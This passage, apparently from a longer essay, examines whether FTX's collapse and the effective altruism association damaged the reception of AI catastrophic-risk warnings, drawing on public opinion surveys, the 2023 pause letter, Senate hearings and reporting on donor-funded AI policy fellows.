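| Rethink Priorities, July to September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| Rethink Priorities, February to April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |

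The researchers had the stronger argument. In their 2024 survey, 8% of people claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a phrase the researchers had made up, while only 5% claimed to have heard of longtermism. The falling figures in the table don't prove that people forgot about effective altruism, because the sampling and the checks changed over time, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that FTX made it famous.

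FTX was much better known than the movement. In Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey of about 5,600 adults, 20% said they had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% of FTX, both slightly down on the year before. Most people who knew of Bankman-Fried therefore knew nothing of the movement, and could not have held his fraud against it. Only 1–2% said they had heard of Bostrom, no more than for a fictitious name, so very few people can have rejected his arguments because of his email.

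### What people thought of the movement

Among the few people who knew about effective altruism, about 99% did not mention FTX, according to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a roundup of survey results from June 2023. Their attitudes towards the movement were still positive, and may even have improved since before the collapse.

People who had heard of both effective altruism and FTX were much more hostile to the movement than those who had heard only of effective altruism. The difference was 1.5 standard deviations (d = −1.5), with large uncertainty because so few people had heard of both. If opinions in each group follow a bell curve, about 93% of those who had not heard of FTX liked effective altruism more than the average person who had. The 2025 survey also found lower ratings among people who had heard of FTX. Among those who passed the stringent test, they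 gave the movement an average of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from people who had not heard of FTX. On the permissive test, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5.

These gaps are not a reliable measure of the damage FTX did, for two reasons. The surveys compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they learned of the tie, and someone who keeps up with financial scandals may be more skeptical of any charity. The scoring also builds in part of the result, because a respondent who explained effective altruism by referring to its scandals passed the stringent test. Some people may know the movement only as the thing Bankman-Fried believed in. In the 2024 survey of 4,890 adults, described in Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, nine respondents alluded to FTX when explaining effective altruism. All nine disliked it, and they made up more than half of everyone who did. The tie probably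 lowered opinion among people who knew of it, but a result based on so few people can't show by how much.

Effective altruism recruits at universities, but in a campus survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023, only 13 of the 233 students who had encountered it (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. One reader of the roundup objected that the survey had asked what effective altruism meant and where students first heard of it. A student who had known about the movement for years and come to dislike it in November could answer both questions without mentioning FTX. Asking directly about concerns would have been a better test. In May 2023 the movement's campus organisers, who had every reason to notice hostility, rated their worry about how students saw their groups at only 3.8 out of 10. Just two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

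This evidence concerns effective altruism, and a person can dislike the movement while fearing AI. In the 2024 *Pulse* survey, Democrats and Republicans rated AI risk as about equally important, whereas on climate change Democrats averaged 8.7 and Republicans 5.8. If the public had come to see AI risk as a disgraced Democratic donor's cause, Republicans would probably have rated it noticeably lower.

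Goodwill toward effective altruism had declined slightly by 2025, but FTX is an unlikely cause. The surveys gave people who had not heard of effective altruism a short description of it, which mentioned AI. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of these people who responded positively fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and from 73% to 67% among Democrats. They were learning about the idea for the first time, more than two years after the bankruptcy. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement, but the 2025 survey came well before those attacks and cannot measure their effect.

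### The damage inside the movement

Effective altruists themselves reacted far more strongly. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 members who answered in December 2022. On a ten-point scale, their average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being before the collapse. This drop is larger than it looks, because most people give scores within a narrow range on such scales. Among the 951 people who gave both a before and an after score, 43% had become less satisfied and 4% more satisfied.

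Members mostly blamed people and institutions and kept their beliefs. About 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 58% had new concerns about its central organisations, but only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles. Keeping their beliefs was reasonable, though members also had a motive to protect ideas they had built careers on. Those who gave most priority to longtermist causes, including AI, reported less concern than those who prioritised reducing global poverty. The survey probably understates the reaction, since people who had already left in disgust were unlikely to fill it in.

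Members' behavior afterwards suggests that the harm lasted. The movement's newsletter was gaining about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost about 150 a month over the next nine months. New pledges through Giving What We Can, whose members promise a share of their income to charity, were about 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022. Some of this decline may reflect smaller recruitment budgets, because FTX had been expected to be one of the movement's biggest funders.

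The loss of money harmed AI safety separately from the loss of reputation, and perhaps more. A researcher who loses a grant publishes less and briefs fewer officials, even if every official still trusts them. But the June 2023 roundup, drawing on conversations with fundraisers, reports that most large donors had not changed their giving, that a few were giving more to fill the gap, and that a couple had become warier of funding the movement's expansion. Its author's best guess was that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. Donors seem to have remained willing to fund AI safety while growing more cautious about effective altruism as a brand.

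In December 2022, 38% of effective altruism community members surveyed said the FTX crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves publicly with the movement. In a smaller survey a year later, 31% said they had stopped using the name "effective altruism" while continuing to promote its ideas or projects.

### Whether legislators and journalists reacted

National polls are a poor guide to opinion among congressional staff because awareness of effective altruism rises steeply with education. In April 2022, 11.7% of people with graduate degrees passed the permissive test, compared with 3.7% of those whose education ended with high school. Awareness is also higher among the well paid, people between 25 and 45, and graduates of top universities. Many congressional aides and political reporters fit this description. If 1% of the country knew the movement well enough to dislike it for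 FTX, the share in those jobs was probably several times greater.

There is little direct evidence about policy audiences such as Senate staff. The roundup reports claims that people in policy work were "unusually spooked" by FTX. It calls this plausible, but one co-author suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much anyone else cared about the movement's troubles. Rethink Priorities surveyed some better-educated and better-informed Americans in February and March 2023, but the roundup gives no separate results for them, and educated adults in general are very different from Senate staff.

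The alarm among policy staff is therefore better evidence about the advocates than about the officials they advised. An adviser whose career depends on access to officials has good reason to fear a tie to a fraudster as famous as Sam Bankman-Fried, even if no official ever raises it. But advisers also spend their days with officials and may have noticed something that polls did not measure. Neither explanation can be ruled out without knowing what legislators said to them.

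Legislators' actions show little sign of a reaction to the collapse. Congress passed a statute on global catastrophic risks within weeks of the bankruptcy, and in November 2022 few legislators had taken a position on AI catastrophe that they could abandon. Journalists reacted more clearly, noticing the movement's tie to FTX at once and repeatedly mentioning it, although a reporter can describe a movement's disgrace without deciding that its warnings are false.

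The habit of not mentioning effective altruism makes FTX's effect harder to measure. An official who hears a warning about AI from an adviser who never mentions the movement cannot hold FTX against the warning, so the omission probably protected the argument for a while. But a reporter or an opponent could still uncover the tie, and an official who learns of it that way may wonder why the adviser kept quiet.

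## Open letters and Senate hearings in 2023

Four and a half months after FTX filed for bankruptcy, warnings about AI reached a much larger audience. On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Over the next nine months politicians heard similar warnings from Elon Musk, a writer few of them knew, eminent scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies. They reacted very differently to each, but the claims also varied with the speaker, so it is hard to tell how much reputation affected the reactions.

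### The pause letter

The letter mixed ordinary worries with catastrophic ones. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes the signatories asking whether to automate away all the jobs, build minds that might replace people, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". They wanted to take such decisions away from "unelected tech leaders". More than 1,000 people signed within a day or so, and over 30,000 eventually did. Yoshua Bengio was among them, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

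The most famous signatory, Elon Musk, was also a benefactor of the institute. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other donor it listed. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018. The spinellis.gr blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* accepted that the risks the letter described were real but questioned the motive. It argued that a pause would hold back OpenAI, which had the most powerful model, while its rivals caught up, and that many of the signatories worked for those rivals. Musk made this suspicion more plausible in July by launching his own AI company, xAI.

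That is a good reason to discount Musk's signature but a poor one to discount Bengio's, since Bengio ran an academic institute. The organisers also damaged the letter's credibility by verifying signatures only after pranksters had added the names of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. This was a good reason to give less weight to the number of signatures.

The sharpest reply came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The letter had cited their paper on the harms of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Mitchell told Reuters that the letter put forward "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", and that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have. In a joint statement on 31 March, the four called the institute a "longtermist organization" and linked it to a vision of posthumans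 who colonise space and create trillions of digital people.

The description was a fair comment on the institute's priorities, but it didn't address the letter's arguments. The letter raised job losses and misinformation as well as loss of control, and none of these worries depends on longtermism. Mitchell had a better objection to the proposal itself, that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". A lab would have needed to know this to obey the pause.

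Journalists associated the letter mainly with Musk. Both PC Gamer and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* named him in the headline and mentioned his foundation's funding. The reporters highlighted the tie to Musk, a billionaire with a business interest, rather than one to the bankrupt Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fraud had been in the news since November 2022.

### Laughter at the White House

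On the day the letter appeared, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter far too mild. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes the article's main claims. Yudkowsky wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. He wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

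The next afternoon Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both documents with Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Doocy first said that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted the government to regulate it. Jean-Pierre answered soberly, citing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had released the previous October, and a "comprehensive process" that was under way.

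Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky, whom he introduced as an expert from the institute, and asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree "that does not sound good". Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed, and she complimented his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She repeated that there was a process and said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, but the joking continued until she thanked him "for the drama" and moved on. The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", the detention of the American journalist Evan Gershkovich in Russia.

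Press coverage focused on the laughter. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* referred to a "looming robot apocalypse", and The Independent published Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (2023).

Nobody in the exchange mentioned effective altruism, FTX or anything else to Yudkowsky's discredit, and Doocy introduced him respectfully, so the exchange does not show that the warnings had a damaged reputation. People in the room found the claim funny because it was so extreme, and because a reporter was reading it out deadpan between questions about baseball and hostages.

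The two answers come close to a natural experiment, because the same official answered the same reporter on the same subject a minute apart, but too much else differed. A thousand people had signed one document, while one person had written the other. It is easier to agree that AI poses "profound risks" than that it will kill everyone on Earth, and a six-month pause is a smaller request than a permanent worldwide ban. Even Yudkowsky's claim might have received a polite hearing if a thousand eminent people had signed it, and something close to that happened two months later.

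### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google after a decade there so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it affected the company. He was an unusually credible source because he had helped invent the technology, had no history with effective altruism, and had given up a senior job to speak. Many computer scientists said he was wrong, but it was hard to argue that he was speaking for commercial gain.

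On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). More than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

The organisers had avoided most of the pause letter's problems. They proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that a shorter list of public figures was also easier to verify. The commenter was pleased to see names from well outside the AI industry, including the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the Taiwanese politician Audrey Tang.

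The drawback of a statement that asks for no action is that people can agree with it without committing to any. Executives could sign without promising to slow down, and politicians could agree without promising to vote for anything.

The Center for AI Safety had a much closer tie to Bankman-Fried than Yudkowsky or the pause letter did, because FTX had given it $6.5 million in 2022. The payment became widely known only in October 2023, when FTX's lawyers tried to trace the money. Few people who read the statement in May could have known about it, so the statement's warm reception does not prove that they would have overlooked the tie.

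In July the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies, covering matters such as security testing and transparency. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, welcomed them but complained that they were vague and unenforceable. The commitments came less than four months after the laughter. The scientists' warnings may have helped, but so did the spread of ChatGPT, which had made AI impossible for any administration to ignore.

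### The Senate hears from Altman

On 16 May, two weeks before the one-sentence statement, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor who had criticised the AI industry for years and had signed the pause letter. Thirteen senators attended. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains much alarm but very little about catastrophe.

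Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, began with harms that had already happened, such as disinformation, housing discrimination and voice cloning. He said perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs. Later he quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and told him, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs".

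Altman could not have meant unemployment, since it does not threaten humanity's existence. But he didn't correct the senator. He talked about jobs, said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", and predicted that future jobs would be better. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Pressed to respond, Altman said, without mentioning extinction, that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

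Blumenthal had found the warning and thought it important enough to read aloud, but he treated it as a problem that senators already knew how to discuss. Altman's politeness made the misunderstanding worse. Blumenthal showed no distrust of Altman, whom he had just praised for calling attention to the dangers, so a plain warning can be misunderstood even when the listener likes the person who gave it.

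John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, gave the most vivid statement of the danger. He asked the witnesses to assume that the AI community had a "berserk wing" that might use the technology to "kill all of us" and make the dying painful throughout. It is unclear how seriously he meant this. He offered it as one of three hypotheses, along with the ideas that Congress understood little about AI and that it might be eager to regulate anyway. His purpose was to get the witnesses to name specific rules.

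At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable AI systems, with tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which abilities should trigger a licence, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. Catastrophic risk therefore came up mostly as a list of capabilities to test for. Near the end, Gary Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman agreed that they should make time for it.

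Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had opened by asking whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. But the dangers he said he had heard about were lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour and opinions, and corrupted elections. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), put elections and company liability in its headline.

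Several senators did ask about motives:

- **Money.** Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of it. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI, and Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent.
- **The wish for regulation.** Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked Altman why he was so willing to have an agency.
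- **Corporate power.** Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said it was terrifying how few companies controlled so much, and noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic.

These were reasonable questions, and the senators mostly accepted the answers. Booker told Altman that he believed in his values. Marcus, who had criticized OpenAI that morning for drifting from its mission, volunteered that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent" to someone sitting beside him. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) described his openness to oversight as a "marked contrast" with earlier technology leaders.

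The pause letter got less support, but not because of who was behind it. Hawley described its supporters as an eclectic group, "everybody from Andrew Yang to Elon Musk", and seriously asked the witnesses whether they were right. Altman thought that safety standards mattered more than a fixed period of delay. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal said that America's adversaries would not wait, and Booker said that nobody had the power to enforce a pause. Even Marcus conceded that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem. Most Americans favoured a pause in polls that spring, so the senators were not simply following the public. They also did not shun the institute that had organised the letter, since Blumenthal entered a memorandum from it into the record.

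Nobody at the hearing mentioned effective altruism or FTX, but Altman was not an effective altruist, so a senator who disliked the movement had no particular reason to bring it up with him. The next hearing was a better test of whether senators would raise the association.

### Amodei, Bengio and Russell

On 25 July the subcommittee heard from three people who took catastrophic risk seriously. Dario Amodei was the chief executive of Anthropic, in which FTX had invested about $500 million. Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley had links to effective altruism. Bengio had come to the subject independently of the movement.

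Their testimony was far more specific than Altman's. Amodei described a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is not in textbooks or on Google, and the study found that current AI could supply parts of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that AI systems would supply the rest within two to three years. Bengio said that AI might reach human-level intelligence in as little as five years, and guessed that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. Russell recalled Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would eventually take control, and compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens.

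Blumenthal had changed his tone in the Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I.* transcript (2024), where he said people were riveted by the image of an AI "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" and spoke of "potentially even human extinction". He imagined a superhuman AI creating a pandemic virus, deciding that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or poisoning Washington's water supply. He still worried about job losses, which he called one of the worst nightmares.

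Four senators questioned witnesses at both hearings, which allows a before-and-after comparison of the same people.

| Senator | Main worries on 16 May | Main worries on 25 July |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (Democrat) | Job losses, deception, accuracy | Loss of control, extinction, elections, job losses |
| Hawley (Republican) | Manipulation of voters and users, job losses, privacy | Control by a few companies, chips from Taiwan, exploited workers |
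| Klobuchar (Democrat) | False election information, pay for local news | Fake political videos, scams, researchers' access to data |
| Blackburn (Republican) | Songwriters' rights, privacy | Songwriters' rights, privacy, children's safety |

Only Blumenthal moved much towards catastrophic risk. The others heard the same expert testimony and mostly went back to subjects they had worked on for years. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee responded to a panel on the survival of humanity by saying that the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered her a song by a woman. Blackburn had reason to raise this, since musicians are her constituents. But her response suggests that senators' existing concerns shape what they take from a warning at least as much as the reputation of the person giving it does.

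Blumenthal gave some of his reasons. He said the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced people's fears, constituents kept telling him AI was "scary", and many experts besides these three had mentioned an existential threat. The last reason sounds like a response to the one-sentence statement. But the person running a hearing has a large say in who testifies, so Blumenthal may have invited these three because he was already worried, in which case their testimony did not cause the change.

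The low attendance is also a reason for caution about claiming that the Senate had been won over. Only five senators came, compared with 13 in May, though many senators were flying back to Washington that day.

Hawley's questions to Amodei are the best evidence of how FTX figured in the hearing. He wanted to know who controlled the technology, and he asked about Anthropic's investors. He cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million for a stake of at least 10%, asked why nobody had publicised the deal when it happened, and brought up Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. He did not mention the larger sum that Anthropic had taken from Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then awaiting trial for fraud. Neither effective altruism nor FTX came up in the opening statements, the first round of questions, or the start of Blumenthal and Hawley's second round.

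Hawley did not raise the FTX tie in this exchange, which suggests that it had little political use in the Senate that summer. He probably left it out because his quarrel was with big technology companies, and a link to Google was much more relevant to that. He told Amodei that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology, and asked whether Anthropic instructed its model not to help massive companies make a profit.

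Although he distrusted Amodei's investors, he adopted part of Amodei's advice. In the second round he called Amodei's first recommendation, to secure the supply chain for AI chips, "absolutely critical". It suited his own view that America should depend less on China.

People who worried about extinction were pleased with the hearing. The post *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing* on the Effective Altruism Forum said it had dealt with existential risk "a surprising amount". In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended senators and witnesses for their "substantive discussion" of the subject. Both then picked out the relevant quotations, which makes the hearing look more focused on existential risk than it was. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal,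 has a headline quotation about controlling AI, but the first topic it covers is election security.

### The Insight Forums

In September, as Blumenthal and Hawley were promoting a framework for an AI law, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer began a series of closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. The first was on 13 September, a day after the hearing that Miller covered in *Transcript* (2023). Schumer devoted the 6 December forum to "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

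The guests included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eight months after the White House press corps laughed at a claim by the institute's co-founder, the leader of the Senate wanted to hear from Bourgon, who had not softened the institute's position. Schumer also invited prominent sceptics, such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng, so an invitation showed interest in a guest's views but did not imply agreement.

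Closed meetings are also much less informative than hearings. The participants' written statements are public, but they do not show what senators asked, whom they believed, or whether anyone privately raised effective altruism. By December senators had more reason to raise it than in July, because the movement had returned to the news that autumn.

### Did company leaders gain by warning?

The most common attack on motives in 2023, which was unrelated to FTX, was that company leaders talked about extinction because it was good for business. This attack combined two accusations. One was hype, the ethics camp's older complaint that talk of extinction makes the product look impressive and distracts from its present faults. The other was regulatory capture, or regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. A licensing requirement could favour established companies, which already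 have lawyers and safety teams, over start-ups that may not be able to afford a licence.

The hearings offered some support for the second accusation. Altman asked for a licensing agency and saw advantages in having only a few companies at the leading edge, because the government would have fewer to watch. When Kennedy asked who could run such an agency, Altman offered to send him recommendations. A company helping to choose its own regulator is close to a standard example of regulatory capture. Marcus warned the senators about capture, saying that heavy rules could keep out "the little players" while nothing really changed. Hawley said that industry had captured American agencies for a century, and Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that a new agency would be helpless without enough money and scientists.

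Altman answered that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, not on start-ups or open-source developers. A law written that way would remove much of the unfairness, but a threshold that spares small firms today could apply to them as they grow into real competitors.

The evidence for hype is weaker. Altman wrote the sentence that Blumenthal read out in early 2015, before OpenAI existed and when he had no product to promote. Blumenthal's question gave him a chance to raise extinction on live television, but he talked about jobs. Someone using extinction as advertising would be unlikely to pass that up. He may have chosen his words for each audience, since he signed a statement about extinction two weeks later. That would be a fair criticism of his candour, but it wouldn't show that his warnings were hype.

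The companies also took different positions. IBM's witness never spoke of extinction, and she resisted a new agency, preferring rules for particular uses of AI. That suited IBM, which sells AI to other businesses, just as licensing might suit OpenAI. Executives on both sides had commercial reasons for their positions, so anyone who dismisses one side's testimony for that reason should dismiss the other's too.

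Blumenthal said that industries often tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", and then object to every rule they are offered. He sensed that this industry was different. His remark suggested a good test of sincerity, since senators could learn much more from how the companies responded to an actual bill than from their general support for regulation. OpenAI opposed an AI bill in California the following year.

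Even if the critics were completely right about the executives, dismissing every company leader would weaken the argument very little, as long as people without a company to promote were saying the same thing. Consider a reader who gives the danger a 10% chance, and thinks a chief executive would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is only 1.125, so the executive's warning should raise the reader's belief to about 11%. If the same reader thinks Bengio is four times as likely to raise the alarm when there is a danger as when there is none, Bengio's warning alone should raise it to 31%, and adding the executive's should raise it to 33%.

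Many of the people who warned about AI in 2023 were independent of the AI companies. Hinton had left Google, Bengio and Russell were professors, and Marcus was one of the industry's harshest critics, though he worried more about unreliable systems than about extinction. Bengio told senators that academics are not perfect, but that many have no commercial ties and all have reputations to protect, which makes them a good yardstick. He also wanted nonprofit organisations to lead the work on defending against rogue AI, to keep it separate from making money.

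Academics have interests too. A professor who warns of catastrophe may attract grants and invitations to testify, and some of the grants came from donors with strong views about AI. Bristow and colleagues also record the suspicion that well-off people dwell on extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. But these biases differ from a wish to sell chatbots, and it is hard to find one motive that explains why Hinton, Altman and a climate campaigner all signed the same sentence.

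The capture argument is strongest against a licensing agency. Someone can believe that AI might kill millions of people and still think that such an agency would end up working for OpenAI. Hawley preferred to let anyone whom AI had harmed sue the company responsible, and he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to stop AI companies from claiming the legal immunity that protects social media. Lawsuits are harder for an industry to capture than an agency is. But they are of little use against extinction, because no one would be left to bring them, and they might come too late for a pandemic. Marcus made a milder version of this objection in May, when he told Hawley that litigation can take a decade or more, and Hawley asked in reply whether he thought Congress would be faster.

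## Reports on donor-funded AI advisers in Washington

On 13 October 2023, while Sam Bankman-Fried was on trial for fraud, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon wrote about the subject several more times before the end of the year. Opponents of AI regulation could now point to a documented link between a donor who feared AI catastrophe and staff who were helping to write the rules.

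### How the fellowships worked

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that helps people with technical knowledge, mostly of AI or biotechnology, find work in government. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks in how Washington works, then talk to offices that might want them. If both sides agree, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class, after which Horizon became a separate organisation with several donors.

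Politico reported that the legal basis was the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a university or nonprofit lend an employee to a federal agency and keep paying them. The government sometimes reimburses the lender. When Ben Buchanan left a Georgetown University think tank to advise the Biden White House on AI, Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Agencies do not have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office, so outsiders cannot easily find out who is paying whom.

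Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow, though Young's worked mainly on biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI and may have helped turn his attention towards loss of control that year. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the senator's plan to license advanced AI, and said the senator made his own decisions.

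### The complaints and the answers

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues their funders have an interest in. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Critics feared that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors.

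David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy. Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University repeated the ethics camp's older complaint that a focus on catastrophe would draw attention away from harms such as bias. Venkatasubramanian added that Congress might give AI only one burst of attention.

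Zwetsloot answered that Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

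Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work, not shares. He also argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

The two companies' positions make the profit motive harder to believe. Sam Altman wanted licences, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed them in June because they looked "like picking winners". A donor trying to enrich both companies would not have known which policy to support. Skaggs's objection still stands, however, because a senator whose aide recommends licences should know who pays the aide, even if the aide is sincere and the advice is good.

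The reports of secrecy were partly accurate. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed a licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND said this was because the document was not final. The fellowships were less secret, since Horizon listed fellows on its website. Even so, four days after Politico's article, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) said in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence".

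Reporters had also started mentioning FTX when they introduced the movement. Politico called effective altruism "a movement made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried", and five months later VentureBeat said it was "made famous by FTX founder and jailbird Sam Bankman-Fried". Polls suggest that he hadn't made it famous with the public, but these articles repeated the association to their intended readers, people who follow AI policy.

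### RAND and the president's order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) recounted a mid-December Politico report that RAND, which had advised the government since the 1940s, played a key role in drafting the order. RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts, particularly for the section that made companies report on their most powerful models. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the money, and he also sat on a trust that helps to oversee Anthropic.

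RAND said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and that its rules stopped any funder from influencing its findings. One AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation", and the conservative site Liberty Nation repeated the remark. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later wrote to Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

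That match is good evidence that RAND influenced the order or already agreed with the people writing it, but weak evidence that Open Philanthropy bought the recommendations. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, so they had little need for a donor to introduce them. Alstott had also made the six recommendations in public. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican who heard testimony from Alstott and others, said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

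Bordelon made a more serious criticism in an interview with Schreckinger (2023), published as *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. He said Open Philanthropy gave away so much money that Washington experts who doubted the focus on existential risk were reluctant to say so on the record. If that is right, agreement among think tanks is weaker evidence than it looks. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy. A senator who heard the same warning from CSET, RAND and a Horizon fellow should have counted it as less than three independent opinions. The shared warning would still have been some evidence, because donors often choose people who already agree with them.

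Bordelon accepted that most of the people involved were "true believers". He doubted them because there was not enough evidence for some of their fears, which is an argument about AI that anyone can examine. He also suggested that technology donors could be using the focus on catastrophe as a "deliberate distraction" from privacy, bias and copyright. These two claims are hard to reconcile unless the donors are cynical and the people they fund are sincere.

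### Cults, initials and evidence

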